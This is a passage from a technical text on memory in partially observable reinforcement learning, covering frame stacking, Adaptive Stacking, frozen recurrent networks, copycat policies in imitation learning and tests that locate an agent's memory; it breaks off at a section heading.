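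Agents often wander early in training. In the corridor, an agent that picks one of four directions at random stays where it is half the time, because two of the four lead into a wall. If the direct walk from the sign to the junction takes d steps, the random walk takes on average 1 + 2(d² − 1)/3 steps from the agent's last sight of the sign. That is 11 steps instead of 4 in the short corridor, and about 150 instead of 15 in a maze of 16 cells. While the agent is still learning what the sign means, it will therefore often reach the junction after the sign has dropped out of a stack that is just long enough for a trained agent.

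### Choosing which frame to discard

Only two of the five frames, the sign and the junction, matter for the turn. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose Adaptive Stacking, in which the agent learns which frames to keep. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a frame to discard from its stack. The buffer then adds the new frame that results from the action. Ordinary frame stacking is the special case in which the agent always discards the oldest frame.

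With two slots, the agent starts with two copies of the sign and discards one when it enters the corridor. From then on, it discards the grey frame at every step and keeps the sign. At the junction, its stack contains the sign and the junction, however long the corridor was.

The matrices used earlier for the frame buffer show why this memory has no cutoff. With the newest frame in the first slot, a two-slot stack can update in two ways:

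```
           0 0               0 0
shift  =   I 0      keep  =  0 I
```

Applying the first matrix twice removes both original frames. The second matrix keeps the older frame in place, and applying it repeatedly has the same effect as applying it once. An ordinary stack always uses the first matrix, while Adaptive Stacking lets the agent choose between them.

The smaller stack also has fewer possible contents. With four kinds of frame (green, red, grey and blue), a two-frame stack can hold 16 different sequences and a 16-frame stack can hold about 4.3 billion, although few of those would occur in this maze. But the agent must choose among eight combinations of action and slot at each step, instead of four actions.

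Earlier methods gave the agent a narrower choice. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, let it decide whether to add the current observation to a buffer, and Demir used a similar pair of actions, "push" and "skip". In both methods, a full buffer drops its oldest entry when a new one is added, so the agent cannot keep an old cue while replacing more recent frames in the same buffer. Demir's agent also receives an internal reward for storing novel observations, which may not be the useful ones. Demir's method performed poorly in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' mazes, especially with this reward.

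### When the agent can learn what to keep

Let κ be the smallest number of slots with which some policy earns as much as the best policy with access to the whole relevant history. In the T-maze, κ is 2. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that, given κ or more slots, a learning algorithm will find an optimal policy if it can find the best policy for any given stack length and uses unbiased estimates of future reward, such as the rewards the agent actually collects by the end of an episode.

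This proof depends heavily on the second condition. If the algorithm always finds the best policy for κ slots, that policy is optimal by the definition of κ. Finding it is the difficult part, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that for nonlinear policies, such as neural networks, theory generally guarantees only a local optimum.

Q-learning needs a further condition because it updates each estimate partly from other estimates. All histories that lead to the same stack must have the same expected future reward, which the paper calls value consistency. The agent must also keep trying every combination of stack, action and slot. With κ or more slots, Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy.

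Strictly speaking, a T-maze with discounted rewards violates value consistency. If a correct turn is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9, an agent should expect 0.729 in the first of three corridor cells, 0.81 in the second and 0.9 in the third. With two slots, all three cells produce the same stack, the sign and a grey frame, so the agent can learn only an average of about 0.813. The paper lists the T-maze as value-consistent because only the goal cue matters, but that is exactly true only without discounting. The averaging is harmless here because the best action is the same in all three cells. The agents did learn the task, so value consistency is not necessary for success.

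Forgetting matters more when the forgotten events change what the agent should do or expect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. If its stack no longer shows whether it has visited the coffee machine, the correct action can differ even when the stack is the same.

### From 16 cells to a million

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared Adaptive Stacking with two ordinary stacks, one of the same size and one long enough to still contain the sign when the agent reached the junction. In T-mazes with Q-learning, the two-slot adaptive agent matched the long stack and far outperformed the ordinary two-frame stack. The results were similar with PPO when the agent used a feedforward network or an LSTM. With a transformer, which weighs all the frames in its input against one another, the adaptive agent matched the long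 stack only in the smaller mazes. When the number of slots was fixed, all versions of the adaptive agent had more difficulty learning what to keep as the corridor grew.

In one test, the agents trained in a 16-cell maze and then had to solve a maze with a million cells. With two adaptive slots, the feedforward network, the LSTM and the transformer all turned correctly every time, but all three failed with an ordinary stack of 16 frames.

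The feedforward network with 16 frames was bound to fail here, since its stack lost the sign almost a million steps before the junction. The adaptive agent's stack looked the same in every corridor cell, so in the longer maze it only had to keep repeating the decision to keep the sign. But it had to do so very reliably, because a one-in-a-million chance of dropping the sign at each step would have left it with the sign in only 37% of such mazes.

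It is less clear why the LSTM failed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to the single corridor length used in training. When corridor lengths varied during training, an LSTM given the full history also handled mazes longer than any it had trained on.

A robot-arm task tested short-term and long-term memory together. The target moved every 50 steps and was visible only for the first two steps after each move, so the agent needed an old frame to remember it. The agent also needed recent frames to estimate how fast the joints were moving, which individual frames did not show. An adaptive stack of four frames outperformed ordinary stacks of four and 50 frames. In a later test, the adaptive agent still reached targets it had to remember for a million steps, whereas success rates with the ordinary 50-frame stack quickly fell to zero. These later scores come from the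 best models across the training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

Adaptive Stacking shrinks the stack most when the relevant past consists of a few separate frames. In Autoencode, where the agent has to reproduce a sequence in reverse, κ, the number of frames it has to keep, is 156 in an episode of 312 steps, so even the best choice of frames only halves the stack.

### Recurrent memory without training

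Recurrent networks have no fixed cutoff either. Their recurrent weights determine what the hidden state retains. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested whether these weights need training. They left them at their random starting values and trained only the layers around the recurrent units, including the output layers that turn the hidden state into actions.

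They tried this with a GRU and with a linear recurrent unit (LRU). At each step, an LRU multiplies each number in its memory by its own fixed factor and adds the new input. After 256 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about two trillionths of the original value, but 0.99 leaves 8% and 0.999 leaves 77%. An untrained LRU can therefore retain information for a long time if some of its random factors are close enough to 1.

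In the memory test, which was much like a T-maze without the movement, the agent received a one-bit cue, then a run of blank observations, and had to report the cue at the end. The table gives the longest delay at which each network always reported the cue correctly, followed by average scores in three sets of harder tasks. The GRU's score on POPGym, a collection of memory tasks, is derived from the ratio that Wang and colleagues report.

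| Test | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| 18 POPGym settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Seven robot-control settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Four games played from images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen networks retained a cue for hundreds of steps and generally performed almost as well as the trained ones, but freezing halved the longest delay the LRU could handle and lowered the GRU's score by 5% to 11% in the other tests. The frozen LRU's lead in the image-based games comes from only five training runs per task, so it isn't strong evidence that freezing helps.

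Wang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which frozen networks failed at two counting tasks and a task that required accumulating evidence. A count may be harder to recover from a random memory than a single cue, because it has to change correctly with each relevant event. But those agents used a different training algorithm, so freezing may not have been the only cause of the failures.

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, had already found that an agent with a frozen random LSTM learned to reproduce time intervals as well as one with a trained LSTM. These results suggest that for many tasks a fixed rule can store the past, and the agent needs to learn only how to read what is stored. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers directly after each recurrent unit, the POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the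 LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU.

In Adaptive Stacking, by contrast, the agent has to learn what to store. Reading is then relatively easy because the frames are intact.

### What the theory of linear memory adds

The linear memory of Zhao and colleagues, which stores evidence for each hidden state, helps explain why slow fading is useful. In simplified form, one version updates the evidence as

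new evidence = (1 − δ) × P × old evidence + δ × evidence from the new observation

Here P is the matrix that moves the evidence from state to state, and δ sets the speed of forgetting. In a predictable environment, δ should be small, so the memory's fading factors should be close to 1.

In a T-maze, the goal stays on the same side throughout an episode, so P doesn't need to move evidence from one side to the other. Suppose the sign is right 90% of the time. Seeing "north" then adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the evidence for north relative to south. Corridor frames add the same amount to both sides, so they don't change the difference. With forgetting, the difference after n corridor steps is 2.2 × δ(1 − δ)^n. It shrinks but always favours north, so in principle the agent can still choose correctly. In practice, the agent must detect an ever smaller difference as n grows, which is the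 same precision problem that limits memory traces.

Zhao and colleagues built P from the known rules of the environment, so their result shows that a suitable linear memory exists, but not that an agent will learn one or that a random one will work. They also note that errors increase substantially without P. If the agent's actions affect the state, the matrix has to change with each action, whereas a frozen LRU applies the same factors at every step. The theory explains why a memory that fades slowly can work, but the evidence that frozen networks succeed in control tasks is still mainly experimental.

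### A cue carried by the agent's position

The cutoff argument assumes that the stack eventually looks the same whichever sign the agent saw. An agent can make the stacks differ by acting differently while the sign is still in its input, provided that later frames show the difference.

Imagine a T-maze whose corridor is 100 cells long and two lanes wide. The sign is visible only at the start. Each corridor frame shows which lane the agent is in, and the lanes merge at the junction, which looks the same from both. The agent has a feedforward network and a stack of two frames, and follows these rules:

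| Position | After a north sign | After a south sign |
|---|---|---|
| Start | sees the north sign, enters the upper lane | sees the south sign, enters the lower lane |
| Corridor | sees the upper lane, stays in it | sees the lower lane, stays in it |
| Junction | stack: upper lane, junction; turns north | stack: lower lane, junction; turns south |

The agent last saw the sign 101 steps before the turn, yet it always turns correctly. Its stack never has to contain both the sign and the junction, because the agent's lane in the frames between them indicates what the sign showed. The current frame at the junction looks the same whichever lane the agent came from, so the agent needs earlier frames in the stack that show the lane to choose the final turn. If the lanes stayed separate at the junction, the current frame would show the lane, and the agent would need only that frame.

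This relay breaks if the agent leaves its lane. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of slipping into the other lane at each of 100 steps and otherwise stays in its current lane. It will then end up in the original lane only 57% of the time. With a stack of three frames, it could correct an isolated slip by returning to the lane that most of the frames show. A longer window can therefore make the relay more reliable, even if it is far too short to include the sign.

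The agent also has to discover the relay. Let a be the probability of entering the upper lane after a north sign minus the same probability after a south sign. Let b be the probability of turning north from the upper lane minus the same probability from the lower lane. If the agent keeps to its lane, the chance of a correct turn is

½ + ½ ab

Choosing a lane according to the sign helps only if the turn depends on the lane, and vice versa. At a = b = 0, a small change in either habit alone brings no improvement. An untrained agent with a = b = 0.1 is right 50.5% of the time, so at first it has only a weak signal to learn from. The lanes also have no fixed meaning, so an agent that takes the lower lane after a north sign does just as well if it later turns north from that lane.

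### Relays in trained agents

Lin's cup-collecting robot, described earlier, carried information in its direction of travel. Deverett and colleagues found a more elaborate way of doing this in an agent that controlled where it looked on a simulated screen. A red flash and then a yellow one marked an interval between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds long. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target.

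A feedforward agent learned this task, but it learned more slowly and was less accurate than a recurrent one. After the first flash, its gaze moved along one path, and at the second flash it switched to another path that led to the target. The longer the first interval, the further the gaze had moved before the switch, so its position measured elapsed time. The recurrent agent kept its gaze almost still while timing the interval, and its hidden units acted as a counter. The feedforward agent was worse at intervals it had not trained on, perhaps because its method depended on the paths it had learned.

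Agents can also store information outside themselves, as with the memory bit in the cart task of Peshkin and colleagues. In a version with five locations, the agent learned the shortest route, nine steps, in most training runs, though in some it later lost it. When a second loading point was added, where picking up a load brought a punishment, the results depended on the learning algorithm. SARSA penalized every choice in a failed trial equally, including correct uses of the bit, and did not reliably find a good policy. VAPS penalized unusual choices more and consistently came close to the best route.

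Toro Icarte and colleagues explain why such bits can be hard to use. In one of their tasks, an invisible force pulls the agent away from a cookie until the agent presses a button. A single bit could record whether the force is on, but two standard algorithms did not consistently learn to use it. The agent can write "off" before it has pressed the button, and will then act on a false record. A buffer of observations avoids this because it can contain only what the agent has seen. The lanes in the corridor have the same weakness as the bit, since the agent can enter either lane after either sign.

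*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* examines marks that an agent leaves without choosing to. The agent had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid and received only its current view of the surroundings. In one experiment, it left a trail that gradually faded. A linear agent with 256 weights per action did at least as well with the trail as a larger one did without it, although neither was rewarded for leaving or following a trail. DQN could not learn a good policy with these changing trails, which the paper attributes to DQN's replay buffer.

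This is weaker evidence of a relay than the gaze paths. The experiment measures how many weights an agent needs, not whether it retains a particular event. In the same maze, fixed landmarks also reduced the number of weights needed, though they show only where the agent is, not where it has been. Some of the trail's benefit may likewise come from making locations easier to recognize.

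## When the past is in the input but the agent does not learn to use it

An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its stack, as the ten-frame agent did in flickering Pong. Explaining such a failure means keeping three claims apart:

- The window contains the information, so some rule that reads only the frames in the stack would act well.
- The network could use the information, because some setting of its weights comes close to that rule.
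- Training led the network to use it, so the agent's actions now depend on the older frames.

An agent can learn to use its older frames only if the window contains enough information and the network is able to use it, but neither condition guarantees the next step. A hand-written rule can show that the window contains enough information, and weights set by hand can show that the network could use it. A poor score does not establish whether a trained agent uses its older frames, so one has to compare its actions after matched histories.

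In simple cases, one would expect training to succeed. Suppose the sign is still in the stack at the junction, and let d be the probability of turning north after a north sign minus the same probability after a south sign. The chance of a correct turn is then

½ + ½ d

Even a slight dependence on the sign immediately increases the agent's reward, unlike in the two-lane corridor, where the agent needed to learn two behaviors at once. When training still fails, the cause may be a biased learning signal, many irrelevant inputs, or a lack of useful experience.

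### A hidden force and 32 observations

Idil Gözel's *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* studies a biased learning signal in a small control problem. The agent has to keep a number v close to zero. It observes v 20 times per unit of time and each time chooses a control u, which pushes v up or down. A hidden, randomly drifting force z also pushes v. The penalty is v² + u², so it grows as v moves away from zero and as the agent pushes harder.

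If h is the time between two observations, v changes by

next v − v = h × (average z + u)

An agent that knows its own control can therefore work out the hidden force from two successive observations. The frame-stacked agents received the last 32 values of v but not their past controls, so they would have had to infer those controls from older values. The random noise that agents add to their controls during training makes this harder. But the force changes slowly, over about 20 observations, which is shorter than the window. According to Gözel, the window contains what an agent needs to estimate the force.

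For reference, the best memoryless policy, u = −1.649v, has an exact cost of 0.2196, and the best policy that uses the whole history has an exact cost of 0.1989. Memory can therefore lower the cost by at most 9%.

Gözel trained agents with PPO for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future costs from the agent's input. To evaluate an action, the algorithm adds up the costs that followed it over some period, then adds the critic's estimate of the remaining costs. A setting called λ, unrelated to the λ of memory traces, determines how long that period is. The table gives the median cost after training.

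| λ | Average look-ahead | Current value only | Stack of 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 steps | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | about 80 steps | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Looking further ahead made a large difference, but the frame stack made almost none. No agent of either kind did better than 0.2196 at any λ.

At low λ, the problem is the critic. Over time, the hidden force pushes v away from zero as much as the control pulls it back, so from v alone, large values seem to last whatever the agent does. Because the critic receives v but not the force, it attributes the resulting cost to v itself. At the best memoryless policy, its estimate of future cost rises 15 times as steeply with v² as the true cost does. The agent therefore pushes much too hard.

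At λ = 0, where the algorithm looks only one step ahead, learning in theory converges to u = −24.79v, which has a 35% higher cost than the best memoryless policy. Raising λ lengthens the look-ahead and replaces more of the faulty estimate with costs the agent actually experienced. In Gözel's calculations, most of the excess cost disappears between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99. The look-ahead has to be a few times longer than the hidden force's memory, so a λ that works in one environment may be too low in another.

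These calculations assume a critic that receives only the current value. A critic that receives 32 values could in principle separate the force from v and avoid the error. But the stacked agents did well and badly at the same settings as the others, so Gözel concludes that their critics did not use the past values in their input and behaved like memoryless ones.

Similar costs are only indirect evidence that the agents did not learn to use the older values. Those values could have influenced the agents' actions without lowering the cost, and memory could lower it only slightly anyway. At λ = 0.99, the stacked agents' median cost was lower by 0.0073, about a third of the largest possible benefit of memory, though Gözel treats the two kinds of agent as indistinguishable. A control experiment gives more support, because the same PPO program found the known optimum when it received the hidden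 force as an input. The agents could therefore learn to act on the force but had difficulty extracting it from past observations.

Gözel had first suspected that the agents stopped exploring too soon, because their exploration noise shrinks late in training. Before the runs, Gözel wrote down a prediction that agents with constant noise would keep a low-cost policy at λ = 0.9. None of the five did, and their final costs of 0.344 to 0.360 were even higher than before.

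The study covers one family of environments and one algorithm, and it does not test recurrent networks. Its result for stacking also depends on the implementation. In an earlier program, stacked agents trained for four million steps did reach the memoryless optimum at λ = 0.9. The two programs differ in their initial weights, optimizer settings and observation scaling, and Gözel has not established which of these matters. The earlier agents also trained for less time, so they might have drifted away from the optimum later. The experiments are good evidence that a stack can fail to help, but not that it usually does.

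### Windows as long as the episode

In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues compare ways of giving a policy its belief about the hidden state as input. As a baseline, they trained agents on stacks of raw observations, also with PPO and five runs per task. In five of the eight tasks, the window was as long as the episode, so the stack kept every observation. The last column of the table gives the best result for agents that received a belief and learned from reward alone.

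| Task | Window length | Frame stack | Best belief input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 160 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Odd–Even | 30 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Beacon Sweep | 60 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Faint Beacon | 60 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 60 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Beacon Sweep is scored by the share of beacons reached, and the other tasks are scored by success rate. The comparison favours the belief inputs in the three beacon tasks because they fully summarized the signals from the first step, while the stack started empty.

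#### Beacon Sweep: one frame is enough

In Beacon Sweep, the agent moves around a square arena and has to reach five radio beacons. At each step, every beacon it has not yet reached sends a noisy estimate of its location. These estimates arrive in five slots, in random order.

The agents with 60 frames reached all five beacons in 0.3% of episodes. A hand-written rule that read the newest frame and moved towards the nearest signal reached all five in every one of the 300 test episodes. The task therefore requires no memory, so a failure to remember does not explain why the stacked agents failed. Agents trained on the newest frame alone did no better, reaching 19% of the beacons.

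Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to the changing order of the slots. Flickering Pong posed a similar difficulty, since the visible frames kept shifting between slots. In addition, only 17 of the 1,020 numbers in the 60-frame input belong to the newest frame.

#### Odd–Even: a simple average

Odd–Even does require memory. The agent has to guess a hidden whole number between 1 and 50. At each step, it observes a number that has the same parity as the hidden one and is usually within a few units of it. Gupta and colleagues scored the guesses from steps 22 to 30, when the stack contained at least 22 observations.

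Choosing the most probable number given all the observations is right 88% of the time. The agent with 30 frames was right 26% of the time, the same as simply repeating the latest observation. This suggests that the agent gained little or nothing from the older observations, though it does not prove that the agent was repeating the latest one.

The network was capable of more. Let S be the sum of the observations so far and n their number. The agent could give each possible guess g the score

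g × S − n × g² / 2

This score is highest when g is the whole number closest to the average, S/n. The score is a weighted sum of S and n for any given g. Because the stack contains every observation and the current time step, even a policy with no hidden layer could compute it. By a rough calculation, this rule would be right about half the time, although it ignores the distinction between odd and even numbers. Training did not find even this simple rule, although the network could have computed it from the window.

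The belief-input agents also had trouble, even though they received the exact probability of each number and only had to pick the most likely one. When they learned from reward alone, the best of them was right 57% of the time. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues first trained three kinds of network to predict these probabilities from the belief, then kept the networks fixed while the policy learned from reward. With each of the three, the agent was right 87% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in learning from reward, which indicates only whether a guess was right.

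#### Car–Flag: different results from the same set-up

In Car–Flag, the reward is at one end of a track, and a zone along the track reveals which end. Three of the five frame-stacking agents solved every episode. The other two always went to the same end, so they reached the reward in about half of the episodes.

All five agents had the same kind of network and the same form of input, so the network was able to solve the task. Whether it learned to do so depended on chance in training. But the two unsuccessful agents may never have entered the zone, in which case their windows never contained the answer. A window's contents depend partly on where the agent goes, so an agent that fails because it didn't explore can appear to have a memory problem.

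In two of the remaining tasks, the stacked agents hardly ever succeeded at finding a moving target with an eight-frame window in episodes of up to 400 steps. The last sighting of the target could easily have left the window, so these results are not good evidence that the agents failed to use information they had.

### Keeping each fact in a fixed place

If an agent has trouble finding a fact that moves from slot to slot in the stack, a memory that keeps the fact in one place should help. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compared such a memory with frame stacks. Its agents gathered information about simulated computer networks, and each observation showed only the result of the latest action.

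One agent used a frame stack, with a length chosen from 4, 8, 16 and 32 during tuning. Another received the latest observation and an accumulated record. In the record, a 1 marks a discovered fact, and the update rule for each entry is

new record = max(old record, new observation)

Once a 1 appears, it stays in the same position for the rest of the episode. Simon and colleagues also tested an LSTM and Transformer-XL, a transformer that can attend to stored information from earlier steps. All the agents learned with PPO, and each method had 250 tuning trials.

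The agent with the accumulated record earned the highest reward and learned the task in about one million steps, compared with two million for Transformer-XL and four million for the frame stack and the LSTM. After training, the agents with the record, the stack and Transformer-XL finished the task in about 15 to 20 steps, while the LSTM agent needed almost twice as many.

A 32-frame stack would cover a whole episode of that length, whereas a four-frame stack would lose most of it. But even when nothing drops out of the stack, a fact found at step five moves to a different slot at every later step. In the record, it stays where the network first received it. The record omits the order of events, so it contains less information than a full stack, but it presents the information relevant to this task in a simpler form.

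The record also relies on the designers' knowledge that facts do not change during an episode. If facts did change, an old 1 could be wrong, and taking the maximum would never remove it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such hand-made records may be unsuitable for changing environments, where an agent would have to learn what to keep. They tested only networks of five to eight machines, so the ranking might change on larger ones.

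The agents' episodes were similar in length, but the agents used the past very differently. The Transformer-XL agent skipped the information-gathering actions and tried its options one after another. The stacked agent used what it had discovered for one kind of decision but relied on trial and error for another. The agent with the record gathered the most information and acted on it.

### Copying the previous action

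An agent can also make heavy use of its window but for the wrong purpose. This is a known problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns from a demonstrator's recorded behaviour instead of from reward. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation.

Suppose a driver repeatedly waits at a red light for 100 steps and then drives for 100. The action changes only twice in 200 steps, so a policy that repeats the previous action predicts the driver correctly 99% of the time. A policy that uses the light but misreads it in 2% of frames is right only 98% of the time. But when the copying policy controls the car, the previous action is its own, so once it stops, it never starts again.

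A policy trained to imitate a driver can learn to copy the driver's previous action, even without a list of past actions. A stack of frames shows whether the car was moving, and the network can infer what the driver was doing from that. A single frame often doesn't show this, so adding older frames can make the policy worse by making copying easier. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Dropping the older frames is not always an option, because they may also contain information the policy needs in a partially observable task.

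#### Better predictions, worse control

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tested what happens when the previous action is easy to read. They used two control tasks and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). The game-playing policies received two stacked frames, and in one version of each game a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

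Every policy predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings left out of training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the rewards of policies without the added information approached the demonstrator's, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action made better predictions but scored fewer points than the one that did not. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) describes a direct sign of copying in this kind of set-up, a sharp drop in performance when random noise replaces the previous action after training.

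The experiment supplied the previous action explicitly, so it does not show that the networks would have inferred it from the frames. The standard two-frame stack in Pong shows how the paddle has just moved, yet policies trained on it came close to the demonstrator's score. Whether a network learns to copy the previous action may therefore depend on how easily it can read that action and how rarely the demonstrator's action changes.

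A driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce, provides stronger evidence about real histories. It compared two policies in a realistic video game, one with the car's recent positions as input and one without.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
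| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history again predicted the demonstrator's actions better, but it drove worse on all three measures, although the number of collisions varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55. These results are consistent with the copying explanation but do not prove it, because the experiment did not test whether the policy was repeating its previous action.

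#### Remedies

Learning from reward gives an agent some protection against copying its previous action, because the agent experiences the results of what it does. A car that never restarts after stopping, for example, receives little reward. But learning from reward does not prevent all misuse of the past. In the POPGym Arcade games, agents' value estimates depend on irrelevant history.

de Haan and colleagues use reward to correct a policy after imitation. They first train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, by switching inputs off at random during training. They then run the policy with different subsets, measure the reward and estimate how much each input contributes. For the games, a separate network compresses the image into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty inputs already have more than a billion possible subsets, so the method fits a simple additive model to a sample of them.

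In the two control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the right inputs. In Pong and UpNDown, the corrected policies matched those trained on the same kind of compressed images without the symbol, and in Enduro they improved. In Pong, the selected inputs preserved the ball and paddles but not the symbol.

This works best when useful and harmful information are in separate inputs. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task, the corrected policy's reward fell from −137 to −145. Frame stacks may be harder still, because the same change between two frames can show both the car's speed, which the policy needs, and the driver's last action, which it should not copy.

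Another remedy, which Bansal and colleagues had proposed for driving, is to randomly hide the inputs that might reveal past actions during training. When de Haan and colleagues tested this, it helped in both control tasks but in only one of the three games. In a third method, DAgger, the demonstrator says what to do in situations that the policy gets into by itself. This directly addresses the problem of the stopped car, but it can take a lot of the demonstrator's time. To match the input-selection method, DAgger needed hundreds of answers in one control task and tens of thousands in the other.

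*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* presents a method that learns from recordings alone, for cases where neither trial runs nor further questions are possible. Because the harmful information is known in advance to be the previous action, the method does not have to search for it among all the inputs.

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) placed text showing past actions on the four-frame Atari stack, then added a training term based on human players' gaze. Policies trained with this term scored 571% higher than those trained without it. The text occupied a fixed part of the image that was irrelevant to the game, so training on gaze could lead the network to ignore it. Past actions inferred from motion are different because they come from the objects that people watch.

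Newer work on imitation has not removed this limitation. *GABRIL* (2025), a gaze-based method tested on Atari games, is not designed to prevent a policy from copying earlier actions, a problem it describes as especially pronounced when a demonstrator's successive actions are highly correlated. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains a robot policy to focus on the relevant features of its observations. Selecting the right features is only part of the solution for a policy with a frame stack, because the policy may need an object's past position to estimate the object's speed but must avoid using that position to copy its own last action.

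## Tests that tell window memory from learned memory and from lasting visible traces

An agent's score seldom shows whether the agent relies on its frame stack, on learned memory (information in a recurrent state) or on something still visible. Researchers can find out by changing one of these and checking whether the agent's action changes.

### A flash that appears in one frame

Suppose a light flashes on the left or right of the screen and appears in exactly one frame. All later frames are the same in both cases. After a lag of L decision steps, the agent should move to the side where it saw the flash. The strength of its reaction is

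D(L) = P(moves left | left flash) − P(moves left | right flash)

D is 1 if the agent always follows the flash and 0 if its choice doesn't depend on the flash. The two histories match, so any D other than 0 is evidence of memory. The table shows the contents of a four-frame stack, oldest frame first, with F for the flash and g for a grey frame.

| Lag | Stack |
|---|---|
| 0 | g, g, g, F |
| 1 | g, g, F, g |
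| 2 | g, F, g, g |
| 3 | F, g, g, g |
| 4 | g, g, g, g |

From lag 4 on, a feedforward network receives the same input after either flash, so D must be 0.

The next table gives predictions for four agents that have learned to react whenever they can. The first has a feedforward network and a four-frame stack. The second has an LSTM that receives one frame at a time, and the third has both a stack and an LSTM. The fourth has a feedforward network and receives only the current frame, but in its version of the game the flash leaves a scorch mark on the same side of the screen.

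| Test | Stack of four | LSTM, one frame | Stack and LSTM | One frame, scorch mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 3, no change | reacts | reacts | reacts | reacts |
| Lag 4 or more, no change | no reaction, unless relayed | can react, no fixed cutoff | can react, no fixed cutoff | reacts while the mark is visible |
| Swap the older frames at lag 3 | reaction reverses | no older frames in input | stack and LSTM conflict | no older frames in input |
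| Overwrite the older frames at lag 3 | reaction stops | no older frames in input | can continue through the LSTM | no older frames in input |
| Retrain with eight frames | last lag moves from 3 to 7 | does not apply | still no fixed cutoff | does not apply |
| Reset the recurrent state just before acting at lag 3 | nothing to reset | reaction stops | can continue through the stack | nothing to reset |
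| Reset the recurrent state just before acting at lag 10 | nothing to reset | reaction stops | reaction stops | nothing to reset |
| Mask the mark in the current frame | no mark | no mark | no mark | reaction stops |

In the second row's relay, as in the two-lane corridor, the agent's own position carries the cue. A researcher can rule it out by forcing the agent through the same actions after either flash. The later frames are then the same whichever flash appeared, and the stacks become identical at lag 4.

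A missing reaction is harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't react even at lag 3 may not have learned to react at all. In that case, none of the tests can show where its memory is held.

### Changing the older frames

The most direct test of window memory is to keep the current frame and swap the older ones between two matched histories. For a feedforward agent in the flash example, this turns one complete input into the other, so the reaction has to reverse and the test adds nothing to what D already measured. The test is useful when the agent might have a source of information other than the window.

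Suppose an agent with a four-frame window plays the version with the scorch mark. Its older frames and its current frame both indicate where the flash was. The swap creates combinations in which they indicate different locations. The table gives invented probabilities of moving left.

| | Current frame: mark on the left | Current frame: mark on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Older frames from a left-flash history | 0.9 | 0.2 |
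| Older frames from a right-flash history | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Changing the older frames shifts the probability by 0.1, while changing the current frame shifts it by 0.7. In ordinary play both change together, which gives D = 0.8. This agent therefore relies mainly on the visible mark, but it also uses its window a little. The two effects will not always sum to D. For example, an agent that moves only when the two sources agree depends on both.

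Swapping can mislead when it joins frames that don't belong together. In Pong, the older frames might show the ball at the far end of the court while the current frame shows it beside the agent's paddle. The filters that compare positions would then produce a speed that never occurs in the game. Training has not constrained what the network does with such an input, so its action may change for reasons unrelated to the event under study. A useful control is to swap older frames between two histories with the *same* flash. Any change in the action then comes from the splice or other differences between the histories.

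A simpler test overwrites all the older frames with copies of the current one. This removes the flash, but it also makes every object appear to stand still, so a Pong agent may miss the ball even if it used the older frames only for velocity. The test therefore measures dependence on everything in the older frames, not on one event. Some agents also receive four copies of the first frame at the start of each episode, so they may respond to the test as if a new episode had begun.

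It is often better to change only the part of the input that shows the event. In the flash example, replacing the oldest frame with a grey one turns F, g, g, g into g, g, g, g, an ordinary input that the agent has seen many times. In a game with moving objects, the tester can paint over the event and leave the rest of the frame intact.

A test's result also depends on whether it measures the agent's actions or its value estimates. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may keep choosing the same action even if its estimates change a lot. The estimates are therefore a more sensitive measure, but a small change in them may not affect behaviour.

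When an agent has both a frame stack and an LSTM, altering the current input does not remove every record of the flash. By lag 3, the LSTM has already processed three stacks that contained it. To test how the agent acts without any record of the flash, the researcher has to alter every stack that contained it and rerun the LSTM on the altered stacks.

### Changing the lag or the window length

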